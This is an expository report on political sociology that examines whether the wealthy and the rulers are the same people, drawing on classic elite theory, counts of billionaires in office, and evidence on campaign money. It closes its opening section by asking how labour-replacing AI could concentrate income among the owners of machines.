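# Whether the rich and the rulers can be different people, and what that means for who benefits from advanced AI

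## What it means for wealth and political rule to be in different hands

An economic elite is the small group who own or control a large share of a society's wealth. A ruling class, or political elite, is the group that makes and enforces the decisions that bind everyone, whether or not its members are rich. The two groups have often overlapped, and people have long disagreed about how far they must. Aristotle treated government by the rich as only one of several kinds of constitution.

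Very rich people sometimes get their way in politics and sometimes do not. In November 2020 the Chinese authorities halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, the payments company that Jack Ma founded, two days before trading was due to begin. In November 2026 Californians voted down a tax on billionaires and barred their state from taxing financial assets in future, after a committee whose large donors included the Google co-founder Sergey Brin had raised more than $333 million to campaign for those results, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). Both men were among the richest people in their countries, so the size of their fortunes cannot explain why Ma lost and Brin got what he wanted.

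The first definition includes "control" because legal ownership can understate a person's hold on wealth. Brin and Google's other founder, Larry Page, have long held most of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, with a far smaller part of the shares. The second leaves out people who only influence decisions, such as a donor who persuades a minister. If every influential person counted as a ruler, the rich would be rulers by definition and there would be nothing to investigate. Political scientists draw the same distinction between de jure power, which comes from law and office, and de facto power, which comes from wealth, arms or organisation. In the rest of this report, wealth and rule are separate when the economic elite and the ruling class differ in persons, in aims, or in who can overrule whom.

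In everyday use, power means either the ability to get something done or the ability to make other people comply. In *The Sources of Social Power*, a four-volume history of power, the sociologist Michael Mann calls the first collective power, which people gain by cooperating, and the second distributive power, which some people exercise over others. Most relationships involve both. Workers and employers, for example, fight over wages but also need each other to produce anything.

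Money readily buys the first kind of power but buys the second less reliably. A billionaire can pay engineers to build a rocket, and they come because they like the offer. The billionaire can also dismiss them, but cannot tax, conscript or imprison a stranger, as officials on modest salaries do every day. Mann also distinguishes commands that people knowingly obey from diffuse pressure that no particular person exerts, such as market pressure. Owners may hold a good deal of this diffuse pressure over a government without giving it any instructions.

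### Weber and Mann on where power comes from

Discussions that separate wealth from rule usually start with the German sociologist Max Weber. In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, he defined power as the chance of carrying out one's own will in a shared undertaking even against the resistance of others. He defined a class as a set of people whose prospects in life are alike because of what they own or can sell on a market. Landlords form a class, since they all gain from high rents, but they won't necessarily act together to keep rents high. To do that, they need an organisation that sets out to influence collective decisions, which Weber called a party. A party may recruit from one class, from several or from none. Weber also recognised that power can lead to wealth, as when an official grows rich by selling favours.

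In his inaugural lecture at Freiburg in 1895, Weber complained that the Junkers, the landowning nobles of eastern Prussia, still led Germany politically while their estates were in economic decline, and that the rising industrial middle class was not ready to replace them. The Junkers were hardly poor, but they were an old propertied group that governed while a newer, richer one did not. That kind of division is probably more common than a complete split between the wealthy and the powerful.

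Mann built on Weber, as the magazine Phenomenal World notes, and distinguished four sources of power. Ideological power comes from the human need for meaning, shared norms and ritual, and churches have been its main holders. Economic power comes from organising how people extract, make, distribute and consume things. In *The Four Networks Theory of Power*, the American sociologist G. William Domhoff reports that Mann defines military power as organised physical violence and political power as the regulation of a territory, which means making rules and settling disputes within it. Each source has its own organisations and reach, and Mann holds that none of them alone determines the shape of a society.

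Most theorists treat armies as part of the state. Mann treats them as separate, which Hall and Schroeder call the most distinctive part of his model in *An Anatomy of Power*, a collection of essays on his work. Domhoff lists historical reasons for the separation. The earliest states had little or no military force, and most later ones did not control all the armed men in the territory they claimed. Some conquering armies answered to no state. Even an army that officially obeys a government stays separate enough from the rest of it to overthrow the political elite. So one group in a society can own the wealth, another can hold office, and a third, the army, could remove either of them.

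Domhoff argues that any of the four kinds of power can turn into any other, and he gives good examples. After the American Civil War, the federal army was so small that companies wanting to break strikes used their economic power to buy military power, by hiring private forces. The largest of these, the Pinkerton Detective Agency, had more men than the United States Army. Late medieval merchants gained military protection less directly, by lending kings the money for larger armies, because they wanted safe roads and access to new markets. The merchants also feared the taxing power of the states they were helping to build, and Domhoff describes much of later Western history as a quarrel between economic and political elites.

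Attempts to convert wealth into political office can also fail. Tom Steyer, a former hedge fund manager who had never held elected office, ran for governor of California in 2026 on a promise to redistribute wealth. By May he had spent $213 million of his own money in what CalMatters (2026), a nonprofit newsroom, called the costliest primary campaign for governor in the state's history. His spending had reached $215 million by the morning after the vote, when the race was still undecided (Austin, 2026, *$215 million later, Tom Steyer is running third*). He finished third, and the two places in the November runoff went to Xavier Becerra, a former federal health secretary, and Steve Hilton, a former Fox News host (Jessica Washington, 2026, *In California, a Former Biden Official Will Face Fox News Personality*). A late count in the Miami Herald gave Steyer more than 1.9 million of over 9 million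 votes, so he had spent roughly $110 for each vote he received.

Steyer's money bought advertising, paid posts by influencers and billboard trucks. It could not buy votes, because selling a vote is illegal and the ballot is secret, so a buyer could not check how anyone voted. Becerra ran a much quieter campaign but had endorsements from members of Congress and several labour unions, political and organisational support that a candidate cannot simply buy in a season. Still, Steyer finished only about 200,000 votes behind Hilton, and it is hard to believe that he would have come so close without his fortune.

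### Three tests

The question "do the rich rule?" runs together several questions that can have different answers. It helps to ask them one at a time:

- Persons: are the economic elite and the ruling class the same people?
- Aims: do they want the same policies?
- Who prevails: when they disagree, which of them gets its way?

The test of persons is the easiest to apply, because an investigator can compare a list of office-holders with a list of fortunes, but it is also the easiest to read too much into. Franklin Roosevelt came from a rich old Hudson Valley family, yet in 1935 he signed a law that raised the top rate of American income tax to 79 per cent, against the declared wishes of most other rich men. Politicians of ordinary means sometimes govern much as owners would like. The number of millionaires in a cabinet is therefore weak evidence about policy unless the investigator also compares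 the politicians' aims with those of the rich.

Aims are harder to observe, and agreement on them is ambiguous. Rulers and owners may want the same thing because it benefits both, because one side persuaded the other, or because rulers dare not want anything else. Who prevails is the most informative test, but it has the least evidence because it requires an open disagreement. Politicians who expect to lose a fight with owners may never start it, and an investigator who counts only actual fights will then miss much of the owners' power. The investigator will likewise miss much of a dangerous government's power if owners keep quiet under it.

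The vote on the California billionaire tax shows that the answers can differ even within a single place and year. Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5 per cent tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion. The healthcare workers' union that proposed it estimated it would raise $100 billion. Billionaires spent $378 million to defeat it (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*), or about 38 cents for every $100 the union hoped to raise. About 52 per cent of voters rejected the tax. Voters also narrowly approved the rival Proposition 42, which bans future taxes on financial assets and can be undone only by another popular vote, not by state lawmakers.

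Different people held wealth and political office in California. The governor, Gavin Newsom, was not a billionaire, and the billionaire who wanted to succeed him had lost in June. Matt Mahan, the San Jose mayor whom tech donors preferred, did worse, finishing sixth despite more than $33 million from Silicon Valley, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Silicon Valley spent big in California's primary election* (2026).

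Newsom and the billionaires shared an aim, at least on this tax. He tried in private negotiations to keep the measure off the ballot, and his office rejected the union's offer to cut the rate to 2 per cent. He then endorsed the billionaires' countermeasure. He said that a one-time tax would not fix the budget and was a bad financial deal for the state. Opponents warned that billionaires would leave and the state would lose their income tax, a serious matter when so much of its revenue comes from the rich. The vote alone cannot show whether Newsom sided with the billionaires because he agreed with them or because the state depends on their taxes. The economic elite was also divided, as Steyer's platform shows, so the test of aims has to be based on where most of a group stands.

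The governor and the billionaires were on the same side, against the union and its allies, and the voters made the binding decision. They rejected the tax on large fortunes after the billionaires' side outspent its opponents by more than ten to one. The money alone may not explain the result, because prominent Democrats and the state's main teachers' union also opposed the tax. The same voters were willing to tax high incomes, since in that election they also extended indefinitely a higher tax rate on individual incomes above $371,000.

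The rich would seem to have ruled California if we looked only at Proposition 40, but not if we looked only at who held office.

### Why AI raises the stakes

National income divides roughly into what people earn by working and what goes to the owners of assets such as buildings, machines, software and shares. The owners' part is called the capital share. In the United States, the workers' share fell from 67.8 to 58.4 per cent between 1987 and 2019, according to official figures cited in *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026). That fall is weaker evidence about machines than it seems, because work by the economist Matthew Rognlie, cited in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), attributes much of the measured rise in the capital share to housing and firms' price markups rather than productive equipment. Pay can also rise while the workers' share falls, and *Resolving the automation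 paradox* estimates that further automation would raise average wages. The effect on inequality depends on who owns the assets, and ownership is currently very uneven.

Labour-replacing AI means AI, together with robotics, that can do nearly all paid work more cheaply than people can. Its effect on inequality depends largely on whether any essential work is left for people. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers three cases. If human thinking remains an essential input to production, it becomes the scarce input that limits output, and inequality rises for a while and then drifts back towards its earlier level. If AI takes over some essential tasks completely but not others, workers crowd into the remaining tasks, where they are scarce and well paid, and inequality again recedes eventually, though perhaps more slowly. The human share of the economy shrinks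 towards nothing only when AI can do all the essential work, and computing hardware and robots then become the bottleneck.

This last case bears on wealth and rule because it could move most income to whoever owns or controls the machines. Suppose a small group owns half of all capital and earns nothing from work. If capital's share of national income rises from 40 to 90 per cent, the group's share rises from 20 to 45 per cent, even if it buys no more assets. If money buys political decisions, the group would have far more to spend on them. If rulers can overrule owners, the machines would be the most valuable thing in the country to tax or seize, and the people who command the police and the army would hardly need to own them to enjoy the proceeds. An AI system might also come to own assets in law or control them in practice. The test of persons would need rewording to cover such wealth,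 since some of the economic elite would not be people.

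## Theories of who fills the top positions, and counts of who does

Social scientists have argued since the 1890s about whether owners and rulers are the same people, and for most of that time they had little data. The earliest theories mainly explain why a small group rules at all. Later writers asked whether the rich belong to that group, and some concluded that the rich don't need to. Worldwide counts of rich people in office came much later and fit some of these theories better than others.

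### Why a small group might always rule

The Sicilian jurist Gaetano Mosca gave the simplest argument for why a minority rules in *The Ruling Class* (1896). A hundred people who act together can defeat a thousand who don't, because each of the thousand faces the whole hundred alone. Small groups also find it easier to agree on a plan and keep to it, so Mosca expected the minority's advantage to grow as societies got larger. Who joins the minority depends on what a society prizes. Warriors rule where fighting is the main occupation, and priests may rule where religion is strong. Once the law protects property well, wealth becomes the surest way to join the ruling class. Mosca's argument implies that the economic elite and the ruling class overlap heavily in rich, law-governed societies and less elsewhere.

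Elections look like a problem for this view, since an organised minority that needs votes can lose them to a rival. Mosca replied that voters do not really choose their deputy, because his friends have him elected. Voters can only pick among candidates whom some organised group has put forward. This is true of most elections, but picking among those candidates still gives voters some power. In the 2026 race for governor of California, they passed over both Steyer and Mahan, despite the large sums of private money behind them.

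The economist Vilfredo Pareto agreed that minorities rule but thought that no minority rules for long. In *The Mind and Society* (1916), he used "elite" for the people who do best in any activity, and distinguished those who govern from the rest. A governing elite decays because its children do not reliably inherit the abilities that won it power, while able and ambitious people keep appearing among the governed. Rulers stay in power if they admit these people, who eventually replace them if they don't. On this account, the rich and the rulers overlap for a time, diverge as people outside government make new fortunes, and overlap again when the new rich enter government. The Prussian Junkers Weber complained about were somewhere in the middle of that cycle.

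Critics call the theory circular because Pareto's only evidence that an elite was decadent is often that it fell. That is a fair criticism of much of his historical writing, but a defender can answer that recruitment is observable before an elite falls. A researcher could record how many outsiders each government admits and then see whether those that admit few fall sooner.

Robert Michels, a German sociologist and disappointed socialist, looked for oligarchy where it seemed least likely. *Political Parties* (1911) is mainly about Germany's Social Democrats, who were committed to equality and ran their party by internal elections. A party with hundreds of thousands of members cannot decide everything in a meeting, so it hires full-time officials. The officials learn to draft resolutions, handle the money and run the party newspapers. Most members have neither the time nor the interest to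 learn these skills, so before long they cannot easily replace the officials. An official who used to work in a factory also has a salary and social standing to lose, so he has reason to avoid anything that might endanger the party, including revolution.

Michels described how a ruling group could form without any rich people in it. Its members may have started poor and may never own much, yet they come to want different things than the people they represent do. The best-known counterexample is the American printers' union that Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied in *Union Democracy* (1956). Two parties had competed inside the union for decades, and members regularly voted the incumbents out. The three sociologists did not think they had refuted Michels, because printers earned similar wages, spent their free time together and had strong local branches, and few other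 unions shared those conditions. Michels's "iron law" looks more like a strong tendency that unusual circumstances can counteract.

### Mills, Dahl and the argument over New Haven

In *The Power Elite* (1956), the American sociologist C. Wright Mills argued that the most important decisions in the United States had moved to the top of three hierarchies: the large corporations, the armed forces and the executive branch of the federal government. As each hierarchy became more centralised, its decisions had larger effects on the other two, so the people in charge had to deal with one another constantly. They had often gone to the same schools and joined the same clubs. They also moved between hierarchies, as when a corporate lawyer became a cabinet secretary or a retired general joined a company's board. Mills put members of Congress and local notables at a middle level, well below these leaders.

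Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, complained in 1958, as Domhoff recounts, that neither Mills nor Floyd Hunter, who had found a handful of businessmen dominating Atlanta, had seriously tried to test his hypothesis on specific decisions, which Dahl considered the essential evidence. Under the test Dahl proposed, the researcher must first identify a definite group as the supposed ruling elite, then find a fair sample of important decisions on which this group wanted something different from other groups, and show that it regularly got its way. Dahl also warned that the theory could be made impossible to disprove. If the visible leaders of a town turn out not to be an elite, someone can always suppose that hidden leaders stand behind them, and others behind those.

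Dahl looked for such an elite in New Haven, Connecticut, a city of about 160,000 people, and reported the results in *Who Governs?* (1961). He studied decisions about urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations. He concluded that the mayor and his aides started most new programmes and then persuaded business, Yale and the public to support them. Businesspeople could often block proposals that directly hurt their interests, but they seldom started any of their own. Some residents had money, others had social standing, votes or expertise, and no group had all of these. Dahl called this pattern dispersed inequality. Earlier, the city's old patrician families had dominated its politics. They gave way to Irish Americans and later Italian Americans, whom Dahl called "the ex-plebes", according to The American Prospect's *Model City*.

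Dahl's view became the standard example of pluralism. *Neo-Pluralism*, Manley's critique of the theory, summarizes it as the claim that many elites compete and overlap little. In New Haven, Dahl compared a list of 231 families who had attended a debutante ball with a list of 238 people who had large property holdings or important business posts, and found only 24 people on both. The count measures how many business leaders belonged to high society. It cannot show whether owners governed the city, because neither list was a list of officials.

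Domhoff, in *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, redid the count with different lists. He identified the upper class by membership in any of three social clubs, and he mapped the business network by tracing which companies and law firms shared directors. Of the 319 local directors and law partners in that network, 56 per cent belonged to at least one of the clubs. So did 24 of the 25 directors of the First New Haven National Bank, the best-connected company in the city. His upper-class list, at about 1,350 families, was far longer than Dahl's, and a longer list tends to produce more matches. But those families made up only about 0.8 per cent of the county's population, so chance would have put two or three of the 319 in the clubs, compared with the nearly 180 who belonged.

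This shows that New Haven's businessmen were socially prominent. To determine who decided, Domhoff relies on archives and on Dahl's own interview notes. He found that a Yale trustee had lobbied the federal government for redevelopment money and that the Chamber of Commerce fully backed the programme. A lawyer at the city's redevelopment agency told one of Dahl's assistants that nothing got done without the First New Haven National Bank's approval. The city generally meant to lease land in one redevelopment area, but the bank wanted to own its site there, and the lawyer said the bank would get its way.

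Domhoff's evidence considerably weakens Dahl's picture of a passive business community. But it does not meet Dahl's test, which requires cases in which the mayor and the businessmen wanted different things, because they mostly wanted the same redevelopment. Dahl thought politicians kept voters in mind when they chose what to propose. Walker (1966), in *A Critique of the Elitist Theory of Democracy*, describes the general form of this idea, in which leaders who anticipate voters' reactions give those voters indirect influence. A mayor can anticipate a bank's reaction in the same way, which gives the bank influence over projects it never had to oppose.

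Domhoff's wider theory, first set out in *Who Rules America?* (1967), does not require the rich to hold office in large numbers. Wealthy families and corporations pay for foundations, think tanks and policy discussion groups, which work out proposals that business can accept and train the experts whom presidents later appoint. The overlap between the rich and the rulers should therefore be high among trustees, directors and appointees, and fairly low among elected politicians. Domhoff reports the pluralists' objection that a person's origins and career do not reveal who makes decisions. Pluralists could also point to defeats for business, such as the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which protected trade unions despite strong opposition from most large companies. Domhoff answered that it passed because Southern Democrats, who spoke for plantation owners, accepted it once it excluded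 farm and domestic workers. When those Southerners later joined the Republicans, Congress cut back the unions' rights. This account is plausible, but it also shows that industrialists could lose an important fight when another group of property owners deserted them.

### Whether the rich need to hold office at all

Marxists had their own version of this quarrel, and Domhoff (2007), in *C. Wright Mills, Floyd Hunter, and a Half-Century of Power Structure Research*, criticises one side of it along with the pluralists. Ralph Miliband, a political scientist in London, argued in *The State in Capitalist Society* (1969) that ministers, judges, generals and senior civil servants in Western countries mostly came from the same families, schools and social circles as businesspeople, and that they shared businesspeople's assumptions about what an economy needs. Nicos Poulantzas, a Greek theorist working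 in Paris, reviewed the book the same year. He largely accepted Miliband's facts but argued that a state in a capitalist society has to keep the capitalist economy going whoever staffs it, so ministers' social origins make little difference. He even thought the state serves capitalists best when they stay out of office, because officials can then overrule a single firm for the good of owners in general.

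Miliband replied that if structure dictates policy, it should hardly matter whether fascists or democrats run the government, a conclusion he had good reason to reject, having fled Belgium as a Jewish refugee in 1940. Poulantzas also had trouble explaining why officials would give capitalists what they need. Fred Block and Charles Lindblom later tried to explain this by pointing to governments' dependence on private investment. The dispute affects how to interpret counts of rich office-holders. A high count is evidence that owners' views prevail in government if Miliband was right, but on Poulantzas's account the state could serve owners well even if no office-holder were rich.

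James Burnham, an American former Trotskyist, thought that legal owners would lose power altogether. In *The Managerial Revolution* (1941), he observed that shareholders in large companies had become too scattered and too remote from production to run them, so managers, engineers and administrators ran them instead. Burnham expected governments to take over more and more of the economy, until company managers and state officials merged into a single ruling group that lived off its positions and did not need legal ownership. This group would take control of both wealth and the state from the old owners. He saw the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany and, in a milder form, the American New Deal as stages of this change.

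George Orwell observed in a 1946 essay that Burnham kept predicting that whatever was happening at the time would continue, as when he predicted a German victory. Legal ownership has also remained more powerful than Burnham expected. Shareholders still remove chief executives, and founders such as Page and Brin have kept their voting power. Burnham's defenders can say he was wrong about how fast and how far the change would go but right about the mechanism wherever the state runs industry. Soviet officials personally owned very little of their country's productive wealth but directed nearly all of it, which made them an economic elite as well as a ruling class.

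The American political scientist Jeffrey Winters asked what very rich people need from politics. In *Oligarchy* (2011) he defined oligarchs as people with fortunes large enough to use in defending their wealth and social position. They have to protect their property from seizure and their income from taxes, and how they do so depends on who else will protect their wealth. Where no state protects property, oligarchs arm themselves and rule directly, alone or as a group. In some countries a single oligarch, such as Suharto in Indonesia, ruled and protected the fortunes of the others, but could also threaten them. Where courts and police protect property reliably, oligarchs can give up their weapons and their offices and spend their money on tax lawyers and lobbyists.

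If oligarchs exist wherever there are large fortunes, whoever governs, then we may seem to learn nothing about who governs a country by calling it an oligarchy. Winters can accept this, since his theory is about how the rich defend themselves. His theory still implies, as researchers can check, that rich people should take office more often where their property is less secure. Mosca's argument implies the opposite, because he thought wealth led most surely to power where the law protected it.

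### How many billionaires hold office

The broadest evidence comes from *Billionaire Politicians*, by Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts, three political scientists at Northwestern University. They searched for any formal political office that the 2,072 people on the 2017 Forbes list of billionaires had sought or held by the end of 2020. They counted national, regional and local posts, including ambassadorships, but not advisory councils or campaign roles. They found that 242 of the billionaires, or 11.7 per cent, had sought or held office, and all but eight of these had held one.

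The rate was about 29 per cent in autocracies and about 5 per cent in democracies. Individual countries differed even more, as these figures from the study show:

| Place | Billionaires | Sought or held office | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 319 | 116 | 36.4% |
| Hong Kong | 68 | 21 | 30.9% |
| Russia | 94 | 20 | 21.3% |
| Singapore | 26 | 5 | 19.2% |
| India | 105 | 7 | 6.7% |
| United States | 569 | 21 | 3.7% |
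| Germany | 118 | 4 | 3.4% |
| Japan | 33 | 0 | 0% |

Mainland China accounts for nearly half of the 242, and without it the worldwide rate falls to about 7 per cent. Russia and Singapore are also far above the democracies, so the difference between regimes does not depend on China alone. This roughly fits Winters's theory. Krcmaric and colleagues suggest that billionaires in autocracies take office to protect their wealth, make useful contacts and show loyalty to the ruler. In democracies they have easier ways to exert influence, such as paying for other people's campaigns. These explanations are reasonable, but the count does not establish motives, and countries with insecure property differ from the rest in many other ways.

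The researchers excluded 37 billionaires who entered politics before they got rich, because they wanted to follow the route from wealth to office. Including them would bring the worldwide share to about 13.5 per cent. Forbes also leaves out rulers and royals, including Vladimir Putin, whose private fortunes nobody can separate from their political power, so the count misses some of the people who most fully combine wealth and rule.

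Billionaires who do run for office usually win. They won 158 of the 198 direct elections that the researchers identified, or 80 per cent. This is partly because they can choose when and where to stand, so the rate does not mean that any billionaire could use money to win any office. Six of the eight who never won a post were Americans, including Steyer.

The American rate of 3.7 per cent is low for billionaires but very high by ordinary standards. Krcmaric and colleagues cite research on Americans in law, business, education and community activism, the fields that produce most politicians. Fewer than 4 per cent of those who had explicitly considered running did so, whereas the 3.7 per cent is a share of all American billionaires, including those who never considered running. The American rate may have risen since 2020. After the 2024 election Donald Trump chose billionaire investors as deputy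 defence secretary and head of NASA, according to the political science site Good Authority. In smaller economies, one government can include a sizeable share of the economic elite. Thirteen of the 100 richest people in Thailand joined the administration of the telecoms billionaire Thaksin Shinawatra, according to Kalyanpur's blog *The Price of Power*.

### The claim that billionaires are 4,000 times likelier to hold office

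In January 2026 the charity Oxfam announced that billionaires were over 4,000 times more likely than ordinary people to hold political office, and used the figure as a headline. According to the methodology note to its *Resisting the Rule of the Super-Rich* (2026), Oxfam counted 74 of the 2,072 billionaires on the Northwestern researchers' list as current office-holders, or 3.571 per cent. It then divided the 51,831 seats in the world's parliaments and cabinets by the 6.07 billion people aged 15 and over, which gave 0.0009 per cent. The first percentage is about 4,180 times the second.

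The arithmetic is right, and billionaires are vastly over-represented. But the ratio is so large mainly because very few people hold national office. If billionaires held seats at the same rate as everyone else, all 2,072 of them together would be expected to hold about a fiftieth of one seat. Just one billionaire in parliament worldwide would therefore make billionaires some 56 times likelier than the average adult to hold office. Lawyers would also be much likelier than the average adult to hold office, as would almost any group of well-connected middle-aged people.

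About 96 per cent of the billionaires held no office, and billionaires occupied roughly one seat in 700, so the ratio alone could make them seem far more common in parliaments than they were. The ratio also doesn't show that money won them their seats, since people who build great fortunes may also be unusually ambitious or already close to those in power. Oxfam also dates the office-holding to 2023, although the records in the underlying study stop at the end of 2020.

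A count that starts from powerful positions avoids some of these problems. *Varieties of Economic Elites?* (Bühlmann, Christesen and colleagues, 2025) introduced the World Elite Database, which covers 3,543 people in 16 countries. It has three lists for each country: the chairs and chief executives of the largest companies, the owners of the largest fortunes, and people who shape economic rules. The third list includes ministers, central bankers and the heads of parliamentary committees, but also lobbyists, trade unionists, corporate lawyers and investment bankers. Only 7 per cent of the people appeared on more than one list. The figure was 14 per cent in France and Russia, 12 per cent in China, 6 per cent in the United States and zero in Argentina.

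Many of these overlaps need not involve public office, because someone who owns a fortune and chairs a large company also counts. So at most a few per cent of the people on these lists held a government post and also owned a large fortune or ran a large company. France's high figure also suggests that this kind of overlap is less closely tied to whether a country is a democracy or an autocracy than billionaires' office-holding is. The results give Burnham some support, since most of the people who ran the largest companies were not on the lists of the largest fortunes. They are weaker evidence against Mills than they may seem, because he was interested in people who move from one top post to another over a career, and a list made at one moment misses those moves. The database also has no list of generals.

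Researchers know far more about the people in government than about their wealth. The July 2024 version of the Nuffield Politics Research Centre's *WhoGov Dataset* covers 58,670 cabinet members in 177 countries. A team in Oslo has been adding their social background, education and previous occupation. This will help show which classes ministers come from, but a minister's former job is a poor guide to their wealth. Nobody can yet fully compare the world's cabinet members with the people who hold its fortunes.

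### From office to wealth

Some people are rich and powerful because power came first, or because office adds to a fortune they already had. Truex (2014), in *The Returns to Office in a “Rubber Stamp” Parliament*, measured this effect in China, where more than 500 deputies to the National People's Congress, the country's parliament, were chief executives of companies. Successful firms are more likely to have a boss whom the Communist Party wants in parliament, so simply comparing the deputies' companies with others would be misleading. Truex therefore gave more weight to the unconnected firms that had looked most like the connected ones before the 2008–2012 congress began, then tracked how each firm's results changed over time.

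A seat added 1.5 percentage points to a firm's annual returns and 3 to 4 points to its operating profit margin. A company that would have kept 10 yuan of profit from every 100 yuan of sales would keep 13 or 14. Truex attributes most of the gain to reputation and less to formal influence over policy. Customers, banks and officials seem to have taken the seat as a sign that the party approved of the firm. His method cannot fully rule out that the party picked firms it already knew had good prospects. Even so, the finding explains why a rich person would want a seat in a parliament with little power of its own.

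The pattern also appears outside China. In *Politically Connected Firms* (2006) the economist Mara Faccio searched 47 countries for listed companies in which a top officer or large shareholder was a minister or member of parliament, or had close ties to one. Fewer than 3 per cent of the companies qualified, but they accounted for nearly 8 per cent of total stock-market value. Connections were more common in more corrupt countries and less common where rules restricted what officials could do. Large companies may find it easier to acquire connections, so their size is weak evidence that connections help them. Share prices rose when companies announced new connections, which is stronger evidence because it shows that investors expected to profit from them.

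Holding office can make politicians richer in a settled democracy too. In *MPs for Sale?* (2009), Andrew Eggers and Jens Hainmueller compared British parliamentary candidates who narrowly won between 1950 and 1970 with candidates who narrowly lost. Close results are partly a matter of luck, so the two groups should have been similar in other respects. Conservatives who got into Parliament died almost twice as rich as Conservatives who just missed, largely because companies gave them directorships. The researchers detected no gain for Labour members. This difference suggests that the money depended on what companies thought a politician could do for them.

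If a country's rulers are wealthy because they rule, the overlap between wealth and office is evidence of their power over the economy, not of the power of money over the state. A list of fortunes and offices in a single year cannot distinguish between the two.

### What a name on both lists does not settle

Control is the hardest thing to infer from membership. More than a third of mainland China's billionaires had sought or held office, the highest rate among the 20 countries with the most billionaires, but this does not show that billionaires run the country. The *FAQs* of NPC Observer, a site that follows the Chinese legislature, accept "rubber stamp" as a fair description of the full congress. A standing committee of about 170 members passes most national laws. Party leaders largely decide what the full congress will approve, and billionaires who sit in it do so at their invitation.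 To establish control in Dahl's terms, a researcher would need decisions on which billionaires and party leaders wanted different things. The halting of Ant Group's listing is one that a billionaire lost.

Rich politicians also don't all want the same policies. Steyer ran on taxing people like himself, and the Nepalese billionaire Binod Chaudhary entered his country's parliament for a Marxist-Leninist party, though he later moved to a more centrist one. They are exceptions, since nearly three-quarters of the billionaires' parties that Krcmaric and colleagues could place stood to the right of the median party in their country. That calculation covers only 187 of the 618 offices in the study and leaves out China. It also describes parties, not what the billionaires did in office. Background probably does affect what governments do. *Biographical Data of Cabinet Ministers, 18 Parliamentary Democracies,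 1945-2015* accompanies research that links the class make-up of cabinets to their social welfare policy, though a tendency across many cabinets is a weak guide to what any one minister will want.

Counts of office-holders also miss people who have influence but no office. Krcmaric and colleagues found at least 89 more billionaires in advisory or other informal political roles, which would bring the total to about 16 per cent of the list, and they regard even that as a minimum. In American politics, they write, billionaires have usually done as George Soros and Charles Koch did, funding causes and candidates without holding office themselves.

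## What campaign money and lobbying buy

Like Soros and Koch, most American billionaires who take part in politics pay for other people's campaigns. The advocacy group Americans for Tax Fairness counted $2.6 billion from 100 billionaire families in the 2024 federal elections, about one dollar in six. That money might affect who runs for office and who wins. After the election, it might get the donor a meeting with the winner, put the donor's concerns into a bill or change a vote. Each effect needs separate evidence, because a donor who achieves one may not achieve the next.

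### Tullock's puzzle

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why Americans spent so little on politics. Campaigns cost about $200 million that year, while federal spending and regulation were worth hundreds of billions. If donors could buy policy that cheaply, others should have joined in until the price rose. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) showed that the gap was still there a generation later. Defence companies and people associated with them gave $13.2 million in 2000, when the government spent about $134 billion on defence contracts, or roughly $10,000 for each dollar donated.

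Sugar is a more extreme case. The economist Thomas Stratmann estimated that a $3,000 donation from the sugar industry's political action committees (PACs) almost guaranteed a House member's vote in 1985. A PAC collects money from a company's managers or a group's members and gives it to candidates. Stratmann calculated that without the donations, the House would have voted 210 to 203 to end the sugar subsidy. If he was right, $192,000 bought the industry more than $5 billion over five years. Returns like that should have led every company with a stake in federal policy to donate, yet two-fifths of the 500 largest companies had no PAC, and only 4 per cent of PAC donations to congressional candidates came near the legal limit of $10,000.

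Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that most donors give to campaigns much as they give to charities, because they care about the cause or because a friend asked them, rather than to buy policy. About 21 million Americans gave an average of $115 each in the 2000 elections, far too little for a donor to expect a favour in return. Even the 94 top executives whose records they examined gave about $7,500 each, well below the legal maximum.

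That explanation fitted the politics of 2000 better than it fits today's. Since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling in 2010, donors have been able to give unlimited sums to super PACs, which can advertise for or against candidates but cannot give them money. A very large gift may still be a kind of hobby, since $25 million is the same fraction of a $100 billion fortune as $25 is of $100,000. Donations from companies that all want the same change in the law are harder to explain as a hobby.

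Two other answers to Tullock involve bargaining power. Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan argued in 2013 that an interest group may not need to give much if politicians believe it will otherwise fund their opponents. The group would then have much more influence than it paid for. The other answer is that politicians may collect donations by threatening companies with regulation or hostile hearings. A donation made under such threats is evidence that rulers have power over owners, although it looks the same in the records as a bribe or a gift.

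### Who runs and who wins

Campaign money may affect who decides to run for office. *Unobserved Contributions and Political Influence* (Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and colleagues, 2024) cites research on local elections in Brazil, where spending caps were tighter in some municipalities than in others. The research found that where caps were tighter, more people ran, the average candidate was less wealthy and rich candidates won less often. This is good evidence that expensive campaigns keep some people out, though it concerns candidates' own wealth more than donors' choices.

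Winning candidates usually have more money than losing ones, but this is weak evidence that money wins elections, because donors prefer to back likely winners, who can do something for them in office. If a donor supports ten incumbents in safe seats, all ten will probably win, but they would have won without the donations. Comparing spending with results can also understate the effect of money, because incumbents at risk of losing raise and spend more than secure ones. This can make spending look useless or even harmful.

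The economist Steven Levitt avoided part of this problem in 1994 by studying House races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. Their talents and reputations stayed much the same from one race to the next, while their spending changed. He estimated that an extra $100,000 gained a candidate less than a third of a percentage point of the vote.

In a paper revised in April 2026, Battaglini and colleagues used the deaths of donors instead, because a donor's death usually has nothing to do with how a candidate's campaign is going. They identified the 1,000 largest donors in each election cycle, found 278 deaths among them and tracked the House candidates those donors had supported between 2008 and 2018. Losing a top donor reduced a candidate's chance of winning the next election by about 2.8 percentage points on average. They estimate that the drop may have been as large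 as 9.5 points in tight races. Before the deaths, candidates who would lose a donor had been doing no better or worse than the others, which makes it more likely that the loss itself lowered their chances.

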